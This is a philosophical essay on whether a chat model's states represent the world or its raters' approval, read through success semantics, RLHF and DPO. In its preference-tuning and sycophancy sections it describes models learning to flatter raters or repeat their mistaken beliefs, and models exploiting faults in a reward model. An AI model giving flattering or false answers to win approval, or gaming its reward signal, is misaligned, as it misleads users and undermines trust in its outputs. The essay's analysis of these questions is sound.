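# Human preference feedback as the success condition for chat-model content

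## Success semantics and preference training explained

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about the content of beliefs, which is what they represent and so what would make them correct or incorrect. On this theory, a belief's content is the condition under which the actions that the belief and a desire cause would satisfy the desire. Philosophers developed the theory with people and animals in mind. It is harder to apply to chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, because developers train them partly on human judgements of their answers. An answer might therefore succeed by being accurate or only by winning the judge's approval, and on success semantics that difference would affect what the model's states represent.

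Suppose a chat model is asked during training, "What is the capital of Australia?" It produces two answers, "Canberra" and "Sydney", and a rater, a person whose comparisons the developer uses in training, has to mark the better one. The rater wrongly believes that the capital is Sydney and marks that answer. Training on this choice makes the model more likely to answer "Sydney" in future, because the training process registers only which answer the rater preferred. Anyone who wants to determine the model's content from its successes has to decide whether the success here was the true answer or the preferred one.

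### Ramsey's chicken and Whyte's formula

The idea behind success semantics comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey's opening paper in the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). Ramsey thought that truth itself posed no great problem, because to say it is true that Caesar was murdered is just to say that Caesar was murdered. He thought the hard part was explaining what makes a mental state a judgement that Caesar was murdered, and so true if he was and false if he was not.

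Ramsey explained the content of the simplest beliefs in terms of usefulness. A chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain sort of caterpillar stops eating it, and we might say that the chicken believes those caterpillars to be poisonous. Ramsey suggested that the chicken's behaviour is connected with poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. If they are harmless, the chicken has given up a meal without any benefit. More generally, he suggested that we might count as a belief that p "any actions for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition", and such a belief is true when the actions are useful.

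Ramsey then turned to the beliefs that interested him more, those that people express in words. He said that he did not wish to discuss the chicken's kind of belief and that verbal beliefs were the more proper subject for logic. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, takes him to have ruled out any extension of the chicken account to verbal beliefs, but that is stronger than what Ramsey wrote. A few pages later, Ramsey returned to usefulness. He argued that the importance of a belief lies in its causes and effects, and that the reason for wanting to believe a sentence when it is true is that the effects are more often satisfactory. The 1927 paper therefore leaves open how far usefulness fixes the content of verbal beliefs, which limits its application to chat models because they produce only words.

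J. T. Whyte dropped the restriction in 1990 and applied the idea to every belief. Under his formula, which Nanay quotes, a belief's truth condition (the circumstance in which it is true) is whatever ensures that the action the belief would cause when combined with any desire satisfies that desire.

- A belief is a state that joins with desires to cause behaviour. Whyte had full beliefs in mind, those that a person simply takes to be true.
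- A desire is a state that some outcomes satisfy and others do not.
- An action is the behaviour that the belief and the desire together cause, or would cause if the agent had that desire.
- Success, in the definition that Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, give, is the satisfaction of the desires behind the action.

A traveller who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia will fly there if she wants to watch parliament in session, and book a hotel somewhere else if she wants a holiday far from politicians. The two actions have different results, but provided that her other beliefs are true, the same condition makes both succeed, namely that Canberra is the capital. Dokic and Engel stress that this truth condition stays constant in the world while the goals vary.

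The word "any" matters in the formula because a single desire can leave the content of a belief undecided. The traveller's trip to see parliament would succeed as long as parliament sits in Canberra, whether or not Canberra is the capital. A country's parliament need not sit in its capital (the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague, while the capital is Amsterdam). The desire to see parliament therefore doesn't settle whether the traveller believes "Canberra is the seat of parliament" or "Canberra is the capital", and only a wider range of desires can distinguish the two.

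The word "would" in the formula also matters, because it makes the formula cover all the actions that a belief would lead to, and a false belief can help with some of these without counting as true. Soldiers who believe that they will not be hurt may fight better for it, but the belief that one is safe would also lead to many bad actions. Partial beliefs need separate treatment. Someone who gives rain a chance of one half and cancels a picnic has no state whose truth would guarantee that cancelling was right. Dokic and Engel reply that a degree of belief is always a degree of belief in something, so a belief must have content before it can have a degree.

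Critics have objected that actions can fail because of obstacles about which the agent has no beliefs. Nanay accepts the objection and would keep the approach only for the states that immediately guide action. A more important issue for chat models is that the formula explains the content of beliefs in terms of the satisfaction of desires, so applying it requires knowing what would satisfy the agent. We usually know this for a hungry chicken or a traveller, but it is disputed for a chat model.

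### Error and selection history

Any theory of content has to allow for mistakes. A state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is false on days that are not sunny, and a state that could never be wrong would represent nothing in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a crude causal theory that fails this test. On that theory, a mental state represents cats if and only if cats are always its cause. If Joan sees a small fox in poor light and takes it for a cat, then a fox has caused her state, and the theory implies that the state means something like "a cat or a small fox". That is true of what she saw, so she has made no mistake. The theory rules out all other errors in the same way, because each new cause widens what the state means.

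Whyte's formula allows for error because false beliefs lead to actions that do not satisfy the desires behind them. Teleosemantics, a family of theories on which content depends on what a state was selected to do, allows for error because a thing can have a function it fails to perform. The function of the pineal gland is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland that cannot secrete any still has that function. Most of these theorists think an item gets its function from its selection history. Roughly, its function is the effect of earlier items of that type that explains why the type is still around. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but their function is to pump blood because that effect explains why there are still hearts.

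The philosopher Fred Dretske applied this to representation. On his view, a state's content is what the state has the function of indicating. Joan's state has the function of indicating cats because it became established by indicating them in the past. When a fox triggers the state, it fails to perform that function, so Joan misrepresents the fox as a cat.

Selection in this sense can include processes other than evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some teleosemanticists count learning or conditioning as a source of functions, and Justin Garson would count any process that retains some items and discards others, even if nothing gets copied. Without a broader notion of selection like these, the theory could hardly apply to an artificial neural network, which has no biological ancestors. Functions can also be lost. A penguin's flippers descend from forelimbs that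 evolution selected for flight, but flying is no longer their function, so some philosophers tie function to recent selection only. Whether to count only recent selection matters for a chat model, because it is trained at length on text and then much more briefly on human preferences.

Dokic and Engel set out several ways to combine success semantics with the theory based on selection, and philosophers disagree about which is right. David Papineau combines them directly by holding that the biological purpose of a belief is to lead to success when it is true. Others would use selection to explain what satisfies a desire and use success semantics only for beliefs. Dokic and Engel themselves give history a secondary role. It may explain how a creature came to have states that work as beliefs and desires, but whether an action succeeds depends on the facts at the time. For a chat model, the disagreement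 is about whether to look at what training rewarded or at what the model's answers achieve now.

### Preference tuning, step by step

To build a chat model, developers first pre-train a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not consistently respond to a question with an answer.

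Lambert (2026) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. He prompted Meta's pre-trained model Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then ran on through a governor, a senator and some remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both outputs contained the right name but differed in form, and Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style.

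Before preference tuning, developers usually train the model on sample exchanges so that it learns the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning then starts with comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT followed with small changes, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. The mark is relative, so both answers may be right or both wrong. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only clearer, safer or less mistaken than the other. He contrasts choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish with asking who is president of the United States. Only the second has a right answer, but a comparison yields the same sort of mark in both cases.

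In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers next fit a **reward model** to the comparisons. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward r. To connect rewards with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks answer a over answer b is a's share of their combined strength. With r as the logarithm of strength, this becomes:

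P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. If nine raters in ten prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", the best-fitting reward for "Canberra" is about 2.2 higher than the reward for "Sydney". If nine in ten share the mistaken belief about Sydney, the gap is just as large but favours "Sydney". The developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

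Then comes the **reinforcement learning**. The language model samples answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. Writing π for the model in training, π₀ for the model as it stood at the start of this stage, x for a prompt and y for an answer, the objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

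The first term is the expected reward, the average score over prompts and π's answers to them. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over π's own answers, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, so a large β keeps the model close to where it began. Developers need a penalty like this because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and training too hard to maximize its scores produces a model that exploits its faults.

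Two features of this set-up affect what success could mean: the whole answer counts as one action, and in the standard version the episode ends with that answer, which does not affect the next prompt. If the model says that Sydney is Australia's capital, the episode does not include a user acting on that answer and discovering that it is wrong. The reward formula has no term for the facts about Australia, so they can affect the reward only through what the reward model has learned.

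**Direct preference optimization**, or DPO, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Its starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Since only the gap between two rewards matters there, and both answers have the same prompt, the awkward term in Z(x) cancels:

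P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(β log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)) − β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x))))

The probability of each human choice now depends only on the language model and its starting point. Developers can therefore train the language model directly to make the recorded choices probable, which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In practice, both probabilities often fall, but the rejected answer's falls further. A rater who prefers "Sydney" affects the model through DPO just as through RLHF.

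Preference tuning is now one of several training stages. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which developers train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics. He notes that many teams replace human comparisons with the judgements of other AI models. Current chat models are usually trained with a mixture of these methods. The puzzle about the mistaken rater concerns the part of their training that relies on human judgement.

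### Internal states and sentences, reference and correctness

To apply Whyte's formula to a chat model, we have to say what counts as the belief. One candidate is an internal state, a pattern of activity in the network that helps produce the answer. This fits the formula quite well, since beliefs are supposed to cause actions and in RLHF the answer is the action. The other candidate is the output sentence itself. But the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" had a meaning in English, and was false, before any model produced it, so that meaning doesn't come from preference training.

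Evidence about what a chat model's sentences mean is not automatically evidence about its internal states, because the two can differ in content. A network might have an internal state that tracks Australia's real capital and still produce "Sydney", because answers of that kind have pleased raters. The sentence would be false, but that would not make the internal state false. Ramsey had no need to separate the two, because he took the mental side of a verbal belief to consist of words, spoken aloud or to oneself, together with a feeling of belief.

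Reference is also different from correctness. Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing in the world that it is about, and correctness depends on more than that. In Ramsey's account, each name means an object, and a simple sentence made up of names is true if the objects stand in the relation the sentence describes. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" refers to Sydney and Australia as successfully as a true sentence would, but it is false because the two don't stand in that relation.

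Success semantics can help explain both what a representation refers to and what makes it correct. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* illustrates reference with the concept SNOW, which on this approach refers to snow because of its distinctive role in making our dealings with snow succeed. Even if a model's word "Sydney" refers to the city, we can still ask what would make the state behind the model's answer correct. A prior question is whether a model's internal states have any content at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates that question from the question of which content a state has, and a theory that answers one may not answer the other.

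On the world-directed reading, a tuned model succeeds when its answer fits the facts, so its content concerns the world. On the approval reading, it succeeds when raters approve, so its content concerns what raters believe or like. Suppose a rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia approves the answer "Sydney". On the world-directed reading, the state behind that answer is wrong, because the capital is Canberra, and the rater's mark is a bad measurement of success. On the approval reading, the state is right because it fits this rater. It can still refer to Sydney, since the content "the rater thinks Sydney is the capital" is about the city as well as the rater. When the rater knows the capital and rewards accuracy, "Canberra" is a success on both readings. The readings differ only where raters are mistaken or like an answer for reasons other than its truth.

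## What the success formula gives when the goal is rater approval

Whyte's formula takes a state, an action and a goal, and defines a belief's content as the condition under which the action is sure to achieve the goal. Whyte did not write about language models, so the application to chat models here is not his own. In a chat model, the state could be the pattern of internal activity that leads it to answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, and the action is giving that answer. The goal is harder to settle, partly because philosophers disagree about whether a language model has any desires.

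Some definitions of desire require little. Under Robert Stalnaker's definition, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* argues that language agents, which are programs built around a language model, can have beliefs and desires under almost all the theories it considers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is more cautious. It accepts that some internal states of language models have truth conditions, but finds it unclear whether they play the right role in producing behaviour to count as beliefs or desires.

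Even if we accept Stalnaker's definition, it does not tell us which goal a chat model has, because it explains desires in terms of beliefs, while Whyte's formula explains beliefs in terms of desires. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to everyone who asks for Australia's capital. We could say that it believes Sydney is the capital and aims to answer truly, or that it believes most people take Sydney to be the capital and aims for their approval. Either way, the answer would achieve the goal if the belief were true, so the behaviour fits both descriptions.

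### The Australia question in four cases

To compare the two goals, assume that the rater approves an answer exactly when she believes it is true, and that a mistaken rater thinks Australia's capital is Sydney. This gives four possible cases.

| Model's answer | Rater's belief about the capital | If the goal is to answer truly | If the goal is to be approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" (true) | Canberra (right) | Success | Success |
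| "Sydney" (false) | Canberra (right) | Failure | Failure |
| "Canberra" (true) | Sydney (wrong) | Success | Failure |
| "Sydney" (false) | Sydney (wrong) | Failure | Success |

The two goals give opposite results only in the last two rows, where the rater is mistaken. So no number of comparisons from raters who are always right would settle the choice between the two goals.

The content of the state behind the answer "Canberra" also depends on the goal. If the goal is to answer truly, success is guaranteed if Canberra is the capital, so the state means "Canberra is the capital". If the goal is approval, success is guaranteed if the rater believes Canberra is the capital, so the state means "the rater believes Canberra is the capital".

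In RLHF, "the rater" has to stand for a group, because the reward model is trained on many people's comparisons. If the goal is rater approval, the content is therefore closer to "most raters believe Canberra is the capital", which could be true even if one particular rater disagreed.

The word "any" in Whyte's formula brings in a wider range of desires, which can separate "Canberra is the capital" from "Canberra is the seat of parliament". But we cannot learn whether the model's goal is approval or doing what the user asked by adding more tasks in which raters check answers against their own beliefs. Suppose a user writing a quiz asks for a plausible wrong answer to the question about Australia's capital, and the same internal state leads the model to suggest "Sydney". If the goal is to do what the user asked, the suggestion succeeds because Canberra is the capital and Sydney is not. If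 the goal is approval, it succeeds because the rater believes Canberra is the capital. The same substitution works for every task of this kind. To distinguish the goals, we would need a task whose success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as writing a program that runs.

### Approval from belief and approval from liking

Raters also approve answers for reasons other than truth. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) lists being helpful, concise, elegant and truthful among the qualities that human feedback can reward. Suppose a rater knows that Australia's capital is Canberra. One answer is just "Canberra", and the other warmly praises her question before naming Sydney. If she rates the flattering answer higher, her choice reflects what she likes rather than what she believes.

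Whether approval is based on belief or liking affects how much of the model's content is about the world. Approval based on belief still involves Australia, because a rater who takes Canberra to be the capital has a belief about Canberra. Approval based on liking may depend only on whether the rater enjoys praise or prefers short answers. If tone alone decided her choices, she would approve "Canberra" and "Sydney" equally when the tone was the same. With approval as the goal, the formula would then provide no basis for assigning content about capitals to the state that produces the city's name.

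Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the listener believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy, so people often use the word for appeals to both a rater's beliefs and her tastes. Agreeing with a rater's mistake about Sydney appeals to her beliefs, and praising her question appeals to her tastes. The two can overlap, since many people enjoy hearing that they are right.

Most comparisons probably involve both the rater's beliefs and the rater's tastes. Suppose that naming the city the rater believes in adds 2.2 to an answer's reward and that praise adds 3. A flattering answer with the wrong city then scores 0.8 more than a plain answer with the right one, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 69% chance of winning. If the goal is rater approval, the content would have to combine belief and taste, perhaps as "the rater takes Canberra to be the capital and does not care much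 for praise". Even this would not guarantee approval, because no answer is certain to win under the Bradley-Terry model.

The model may also be unsure what the rater believes, which brings back the problem of partial beliefs. It could then hedge by answering that many people think of Sydney but the official capital is Canberra. That answer might satisfy a rater of either opinion, so neither opinion is the condition for success. Defenders of success semantics reply that a partial belief has the content it would have as a full belief, but Tang (2014), in *Success Semantics and Partial Belief*, finds this unsatisfactory. If we applied the reply to the hedging model, we would have to work out the content of its partial belief from a blunt answer that it did not give.

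### Whyte on what a desire is for

All these results depend on which goal we assume, so success semantics needs some way to identify an agent's goals without already knowing its beliefs. Whyte proposed one in *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991). Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, sets it out in three steps:

1. Some desires are basic, and their content comes from what ends them and reinforces the behaviour that led there.
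2. Whyte's formula then gives the content of the beliefs that combine with these desires to cause actions.
3. Any other desire is for whatever its actions are sure to bring about if the beliefs behind them are true.

Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and gets some. Getting it ends the desire and makes her more likely to go to the fridge the next time she has the desire, so the desire is for chocolate. Both effects are necessary. Chandler points out that a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, but it won't encourage anyone to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry. The third step is for desires such as the wish to be cremated, since a person cannot learn from an outcome that occurs after her death.

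Whyte's first step gives a mixed result when applied to a chat model. Preference tuning is an obvious counterpart to reinforcement, because it makes approved answers more likely. The outcome that training reinforces is therefore approval, and training favors true answers only when the rater rewards truth. In RLHF, the reward model's score causes the reinforcement more directly than anyone's approval does, so the first step, taken literally, could imply that the model's goal is a high score.

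The ending of a desire is harder to match to anything in preference tuning. A training episode ends when the answer does, whether the verdict is good or bad, and the training objective does not describe a desire that approval would end. Developers also usually keep the model's parameters fixed while people are using it, so a user's approval does not immediately reinforce anything. On a strict reading, Whyte's account therefore implies that a chat model in use has no basic desire for approval.

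Theories based on selection history avoid this difficulty by appealing to training, but they do not all yield the same goal. Hofweber and colleagues argue that human feedback can make truthfulness a goal of a model's internal states, whereas *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites an argument that RLHF helps ground meaning through the goal of pleasing the user.

Whyte recognised that reinforcement can be misleading about what someone wants. He imagined a woman, Prema, who wants real cherries but cannot tell them from imitations that taste similar. Eating imitation cherries ends her desire and reinforces whatever she did to get them. Whyte proposed that a basic desire is for whatever would still end it and reinforce the person's behaviour however much their perception improved. Prema's desire is therefore for real cherries, because imitations would no longer satisfy her if she could recognise them.

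A false answer that a mistaken rater approves looks rather like an imitation cherry, but the result of Whyte's solution depends on whose capacities we improve. If we improve the model's, so that it always identifies Australia's capital correctly, the mistaken rater will still mark "Sydney" as correct and training will still reinforce it. If we improve the rater's knowledge, she will mark "Canberra" as correct and training will reinforce the true answer. Whyte meant the agent's own capacities, which favours approval as the goal.

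A defender of the world-directed reading could reply that the rater acts as the model's sense organ during training, because the facts about Australia affect the reward through her marks. But this reply assumes that the goal is truth, because it treats her as a source of information rather than as the person whose approval is the goal. Anandi Hattiangadi made a more general form of this objection in 2007, arguing that we can't decide what would improve someone's perception without making assumptions about what that person wants. Improving the rater's knowledge also wouldn't change her tastes, so a rater who knows the capital may still reward praise.

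Chandler argues that Whyte's three steps cannot work. The formula in the second step requires the content of every desire a belief could combine with, but the first step supplies only the content of basic desires. If a belief also combines with other desires, the second step cannot begin, and if it doesn't, the third step has no connected desires left to explain. This would not matter for a chat model whose only goal was approval, because that one desire would be enough to apply the formula. But if the model also aimed at accuracy, we could not first work out its beliefs from its desire for approval and then use those beliefs to discover that it aimed at accuracy.

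More recent theories also connect desire with reward. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) describes Arpaly and Schroeder's theory as saying that an organism desires something if its reward system treats that thing as a reward when the organism receives it. Pober would instead require the reward system to predict that the thing will be rewarding. It is unclear what would count as a chat model's reward system. The reward model in RLHF is separate from the language model, and a chat model does not need it to answer users. To have a desire on either theory, the chat model would presumably need something inside it that served as a reward system.

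### Brandom's objection

Whyte's formula requires a condition that guarantees success, and Robert Brandom argued in *Unsuccessful Semantics* (1994) that true beliefs do not guarantee it. Nanay gives the example of someone who correctly believes that there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard. If the cupboard is locked and he does not know it, he will not get the cookies even though all his beliefs are true.

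Whyte replied that people also act on a no-impediment belief, the belief that nothing physical will stop them. In the cookie case this belief is false, so the failure does involve a false belief. Brandom answered that this saves the principle "only by trivializing it". The added belief amounts to a belief that the action will succeed, and of course an action succeeds when that belief is true.

Nanay turns this into a dilemma. If a no-impediment belief is defined as whatever belief would guarantee success, then Whyte's claim is trivially true. If it is instead a belief people need to be motivated, there is little reason to think they have it. People often try things they are not sure will work, and someone who doesn't believe the cupboard is locked may have no belief about the lock.

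This objection is more damaging to the approval goal than to the goal of answering truly. A model could be right about what the rater believes and still not win her approval, because she misreads the answer or clicks the wrong button. It would be hard to argue that the model also believes she will not misclick, since training favours answers with a high average score, which requires only a good chance of approval. By contrast, if the model answers "Canberra", the fact that Canberra is the capital guarantees that the answer is true.

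That supports the world-directed reading only by relying on the meaning the sentence already has in English. Success semantics is supposed to explain where content comes from, so it should not assume that meaning. With a more practical goal, such as getting the user to a meeting in Canberra, obstacles matter again, because a cancelled flight could make the user miss the meeting even if the answer was correct.

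### Whether giving an answer is the right kind of action

Nanay responds to Brandom by limiting success semantics to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that immediately guide an action. To pick up an apple, for example, a person has to represent where it is, how big it is and roughly what it weighs. He also drops the requirement that getting these things right guarantee success. It only has to make success more likely, whatever else is going on in the person's mind.

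The last requirement limits what such a state can be about. If someone represents an apple's position and size correctly, he is more likely to grasp it, whatever his other beliefs. He isn't necessarily more likely to lift it, because he may be wrong about how to lift apples. The content of the state that guides his grasp therefore concerns only the grasping.

Nanay argues that pragmatic representations are not beliefs. He describes a demonstration in which people throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first and then adjust. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and need several attempts to recover their aim. During the recovery, their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same, but something that guides their throwing has to change.

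Nanay did not apply this account to chat models, and it's doubtful that it covers their answers. He sets mental actions aside, and his examples all involve bodily movement. Foxall and Pinheiro add in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations* (2022) that he is concerned with basic actions, which a person can perform without performing any other action. Clicking the key that completes an online booking is a basic action, but booking a train ticket is not. The closest equivalent for a chat model is probably producing a single token. Answering a question, or winning a rater's approval, is more like booking the ticket. RLHF treats the whole answer as one action, but the model produces it token by token.

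If producing a token is the basic action, Nanay's account gives no way to choose between the two readings of a model's content. He accepts a similar result for people. Suppose Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, who is also Cary Grant. Slapping Leach and slapping Grant involve the same movement, so the same pragmatic representation guides both. It represents where the man's face is, while other states, such as beliefs and intentions, represent who he is. Similarly, a model that produces "Canberra" to be accurate has the same output as one that produces it to please a rater. Any difference between them would have to lie in states further back, which Nanay's account does not explain.

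A chat model might not act at all. Foxall and Pinheiro raise this issue about a robot that can grasp a cup. We could deny that the robot acts, accept that it acts and credit it with representations, or conclude that actions do not require representations. They leave the choice open, and we have the same options for a chat model. If its outputs are not actions, neither Whyte's formula nor Nanay's version applies to its content.

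Foxall and Pinheiro's main objection is that researchers can establish the content of a pragmatic representation only by finding out what the person believes, which in practice means relying on what the person says. This would be a particular problem for a chat model, because raters' preferences have influenced what it says, including anything it says about its own beliefs.

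## The argument that preference tuning ties content to the world

To apply Whyte's formula to a chat model, we must first decide whether the model aims at truth or at approval. Theories based on selection history offer a way to decide, because on these theories a state's function depends on why training kept it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use such a theory to argue that preference tuning can give a model's internal states content about the world. They posted a preprint in April 2023 and published a revised and expanded version in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026.

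The title adapts the name of the symbol grounding problem. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer program could mean anything beyond what people read into them. He compared the program to a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more words, so the learner never learns what any of them stands for. Language models work with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but a model that has only ever processed text seems to be in the same position.

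Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to show that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world whether or not anyone interprets them. They do not claim that language models understand anything or have minds. They also set aside other senses of "grounding", such as a link between a word and a mental image. An image is itself a representation, so the link does not explain how either one connects to the world.

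### The argument step by step

Coelho Mollo and Millière call their main argument the argument from post-training. They do not number its premises, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. An internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, and has the function of carrying that information for the system to use.
2. People who deal with the world write the text that language models learn from, so a model's internal states can carry information about the world indirectly.
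3. Preference tuning is a form of selection. It strengthens the internal states that make preferred answers more likely, and selection of this sort gives states functions.
4. Factual accuracy is one of the norms by which people rank the answers.
5. Tuning therefore strengthens some internal states because the information they carry about the world makes answers accurate.
6. Those states have the function of carrying that information, so they refer to things in the world, and so do the answers they help to cause.

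Content requires more than carrying information, because every effect carries information about its cause. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it. The function in the first premise makes mistakes possible, as it did when Joan took a fox for a cat.

The indirect connection to the world is the easier part to establish. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and what they think about it comes from teachers, books and news reports, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as a further link in the same chain of testimony. They add that even the form of a text reflects the world, since people tend to describe events in the order they happened.

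In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts that this chain exists but denies that it is the causal relation teleosemantics requires. When a fly leaves a frog's field of view, the cells that detect flies stop firing, whereas a trained language model's states do not change when the world does. He imagines settlers on Mars whose model, trained on Earth, keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. The example shows that a model's information can go out of date, but so can a person's. A sailor out of contact for a year may be wrong about who is prime minister, but the sailor's beliefs are still about the country's politics.

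### Proximate and ultimate functions

A critic can accept the indirect links and still doubt that a language model has any function that concerns the world. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and only the text determines whether a prediction is right. If a web page wrongly says that Australia's capital is Sydney, a model that predicts "Sydney" at that point has succeeded.

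Coelho Mollo and Millière respond by distinguishing two levels of function. A model's proximate function is what it does most directly, predicting the next token. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a real situation accurately. Similarly, a heart contracts, and by contracting it moves blood around the body. Unlike success at predicting tokens, which depends only on the text, success at describing a situation depends on the situation itself.

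This distinction allows for functions that involve the world, but it doesn't show that a model has any. On the theory of function that Coelho Mollo and Millière adopt, a state's function depends on why training kept it, not on what the developer intended, even though they describe ultimate functions as goals that the model is tasked with. They turn to preference tuning because it rewards answers for something other than matching a text.

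### Judges who rank only on truth

Their example is deliberately simple. A developer starts with a model that can follow instructions but has not been trained specifically for accuracy. Judges rank its answers solely by which contain more truth and fewer falsehoods. The developer then uses DPO to tune the model on these rankings.

Suppose the judges compare "Canberra" with "Sydney" for Australia, "Ankara" with "Istanbul" for Turkey and "Ottawa" with "Toronto" for Canada. An internal state that carries information about which city is the capital would help the model give the preferred answer every time. A state that responds to how famous a city is would probably lead the model to the wrong answer every time. DPO would increase the influence of the state that tracks capitals and reduce that of the state that tracks fame. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the state that tracks capitals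 thereby acquires the function of carrying that information.

Researchers have also tuned real models on rankings for factuality, but the toy case is the most favourable one for the world-directed reading because it removes everything besides factuality that could sway a rater, such as an answer's length or tone.

The states of a model tuned this way could be about the world even if the model made many factual mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Kanizsa's triangle, a visual illusion in which people see edges that are not there. Neurons that detect edges fire when someone looks at it, and they misrepresent the picture because their function is to detect real edges. Similarly, a state whose function is to track capitals would misrepresent Australia if it led the model to answer "Sydney".

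A state can represent something and still be wrong about it more often than right. An animal's predator detector may give many false alarms, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. A chat model's error rate is therefore weak evidence about what its states represent. But a state must have carried the right information often enough during tuning to explain why tuning kept it. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a related limit by making their claim only for subjects on which tuning emphasised accuracy. If the judges checked answers about geography but never about medieval law, tuning would not give the model's states the function of tracking medieval law.

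Developers also have people rank answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that these norms depend on the world too. A bread recipe helps a user only if following it produces bread. A warning against mixing bleach with ammonia prevents harm only because the mixture gives off toxic gas. They treat accuracy as the clearest case, which seems right, because a rater can look up a fact such as Australia's capital. A rater who prefers one recipe to another has usually baked neither, so her choice reflects how helpful the recipe looks to her.

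### From RLHF to pre-training

The 2023 preprint concluded that RLHF and, to a lesser extent, in-context learning could give a model functions that involve the world. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, such as a few colour words paired with their numerical colour codes. The preprint was more speculative about games whose rules a model might work out from its training text. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, read the preprint as sympathetic to the view that pre-training alone was otherwise not enough.

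The later version broadens the preprint's argument from RLHF to preference tuning in general, and adds an argument from pre-training. People can describe any situation in many ways. A network that memorised their sentences would need far more capacity than one that tracked the situation and predicted what people were likely to write about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that pre-training favours internal states that track whatever gave rise to the text.

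Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it developed internal states that encode what is on each square. Neel Nanda and colleagues then altered these states to encode an opponent's piece as the player's own. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that it uses these states to predict moves.

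Coelho Mollo and Millière call the argument from pre-training more controversial than the argument from post-training and limit it to certain domains. Othello is an unusually favourable domain because a complete record of legal moves determines the position on the board. Text about Australia does not determine its capital in the same way, because some of what people write about the capital is false.

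The addition still affects the choice between the two readings, because raters play no part in pre-training. The abstract of the journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), refers only to a history of selection and does not mention RLHF. If pre-training has already given a state the function of tracking capitals, preference tuning does not have to create that function, but it could still change it, much as evolution changed the function of the penguin's flippers.

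### Swamp LLM and Lucky Pre-Training

Because the account relies on history, it implies that two identical models can differ in content. Philosophers have long discussed a similar case in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates a duplicate of a human being. Coelho Mollo and Millière construct two versions of this case for language models.

In the Swamp LLM thought experiment, a developer trains one model with pre-training and preference tuning. A second model receives random starting parameters and no training. By coincidence, its parameters exactly match those of the trained model, so the two respond to every prompt in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states nevertheless refer to nothing. The world had no influence on them, so they carry no information about it, and no process selected them, so they have no functions. Without functions,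 there is no principled basis for counting some of the model's answers as successes and others as failures, though even brief tuning would begin to provide one.

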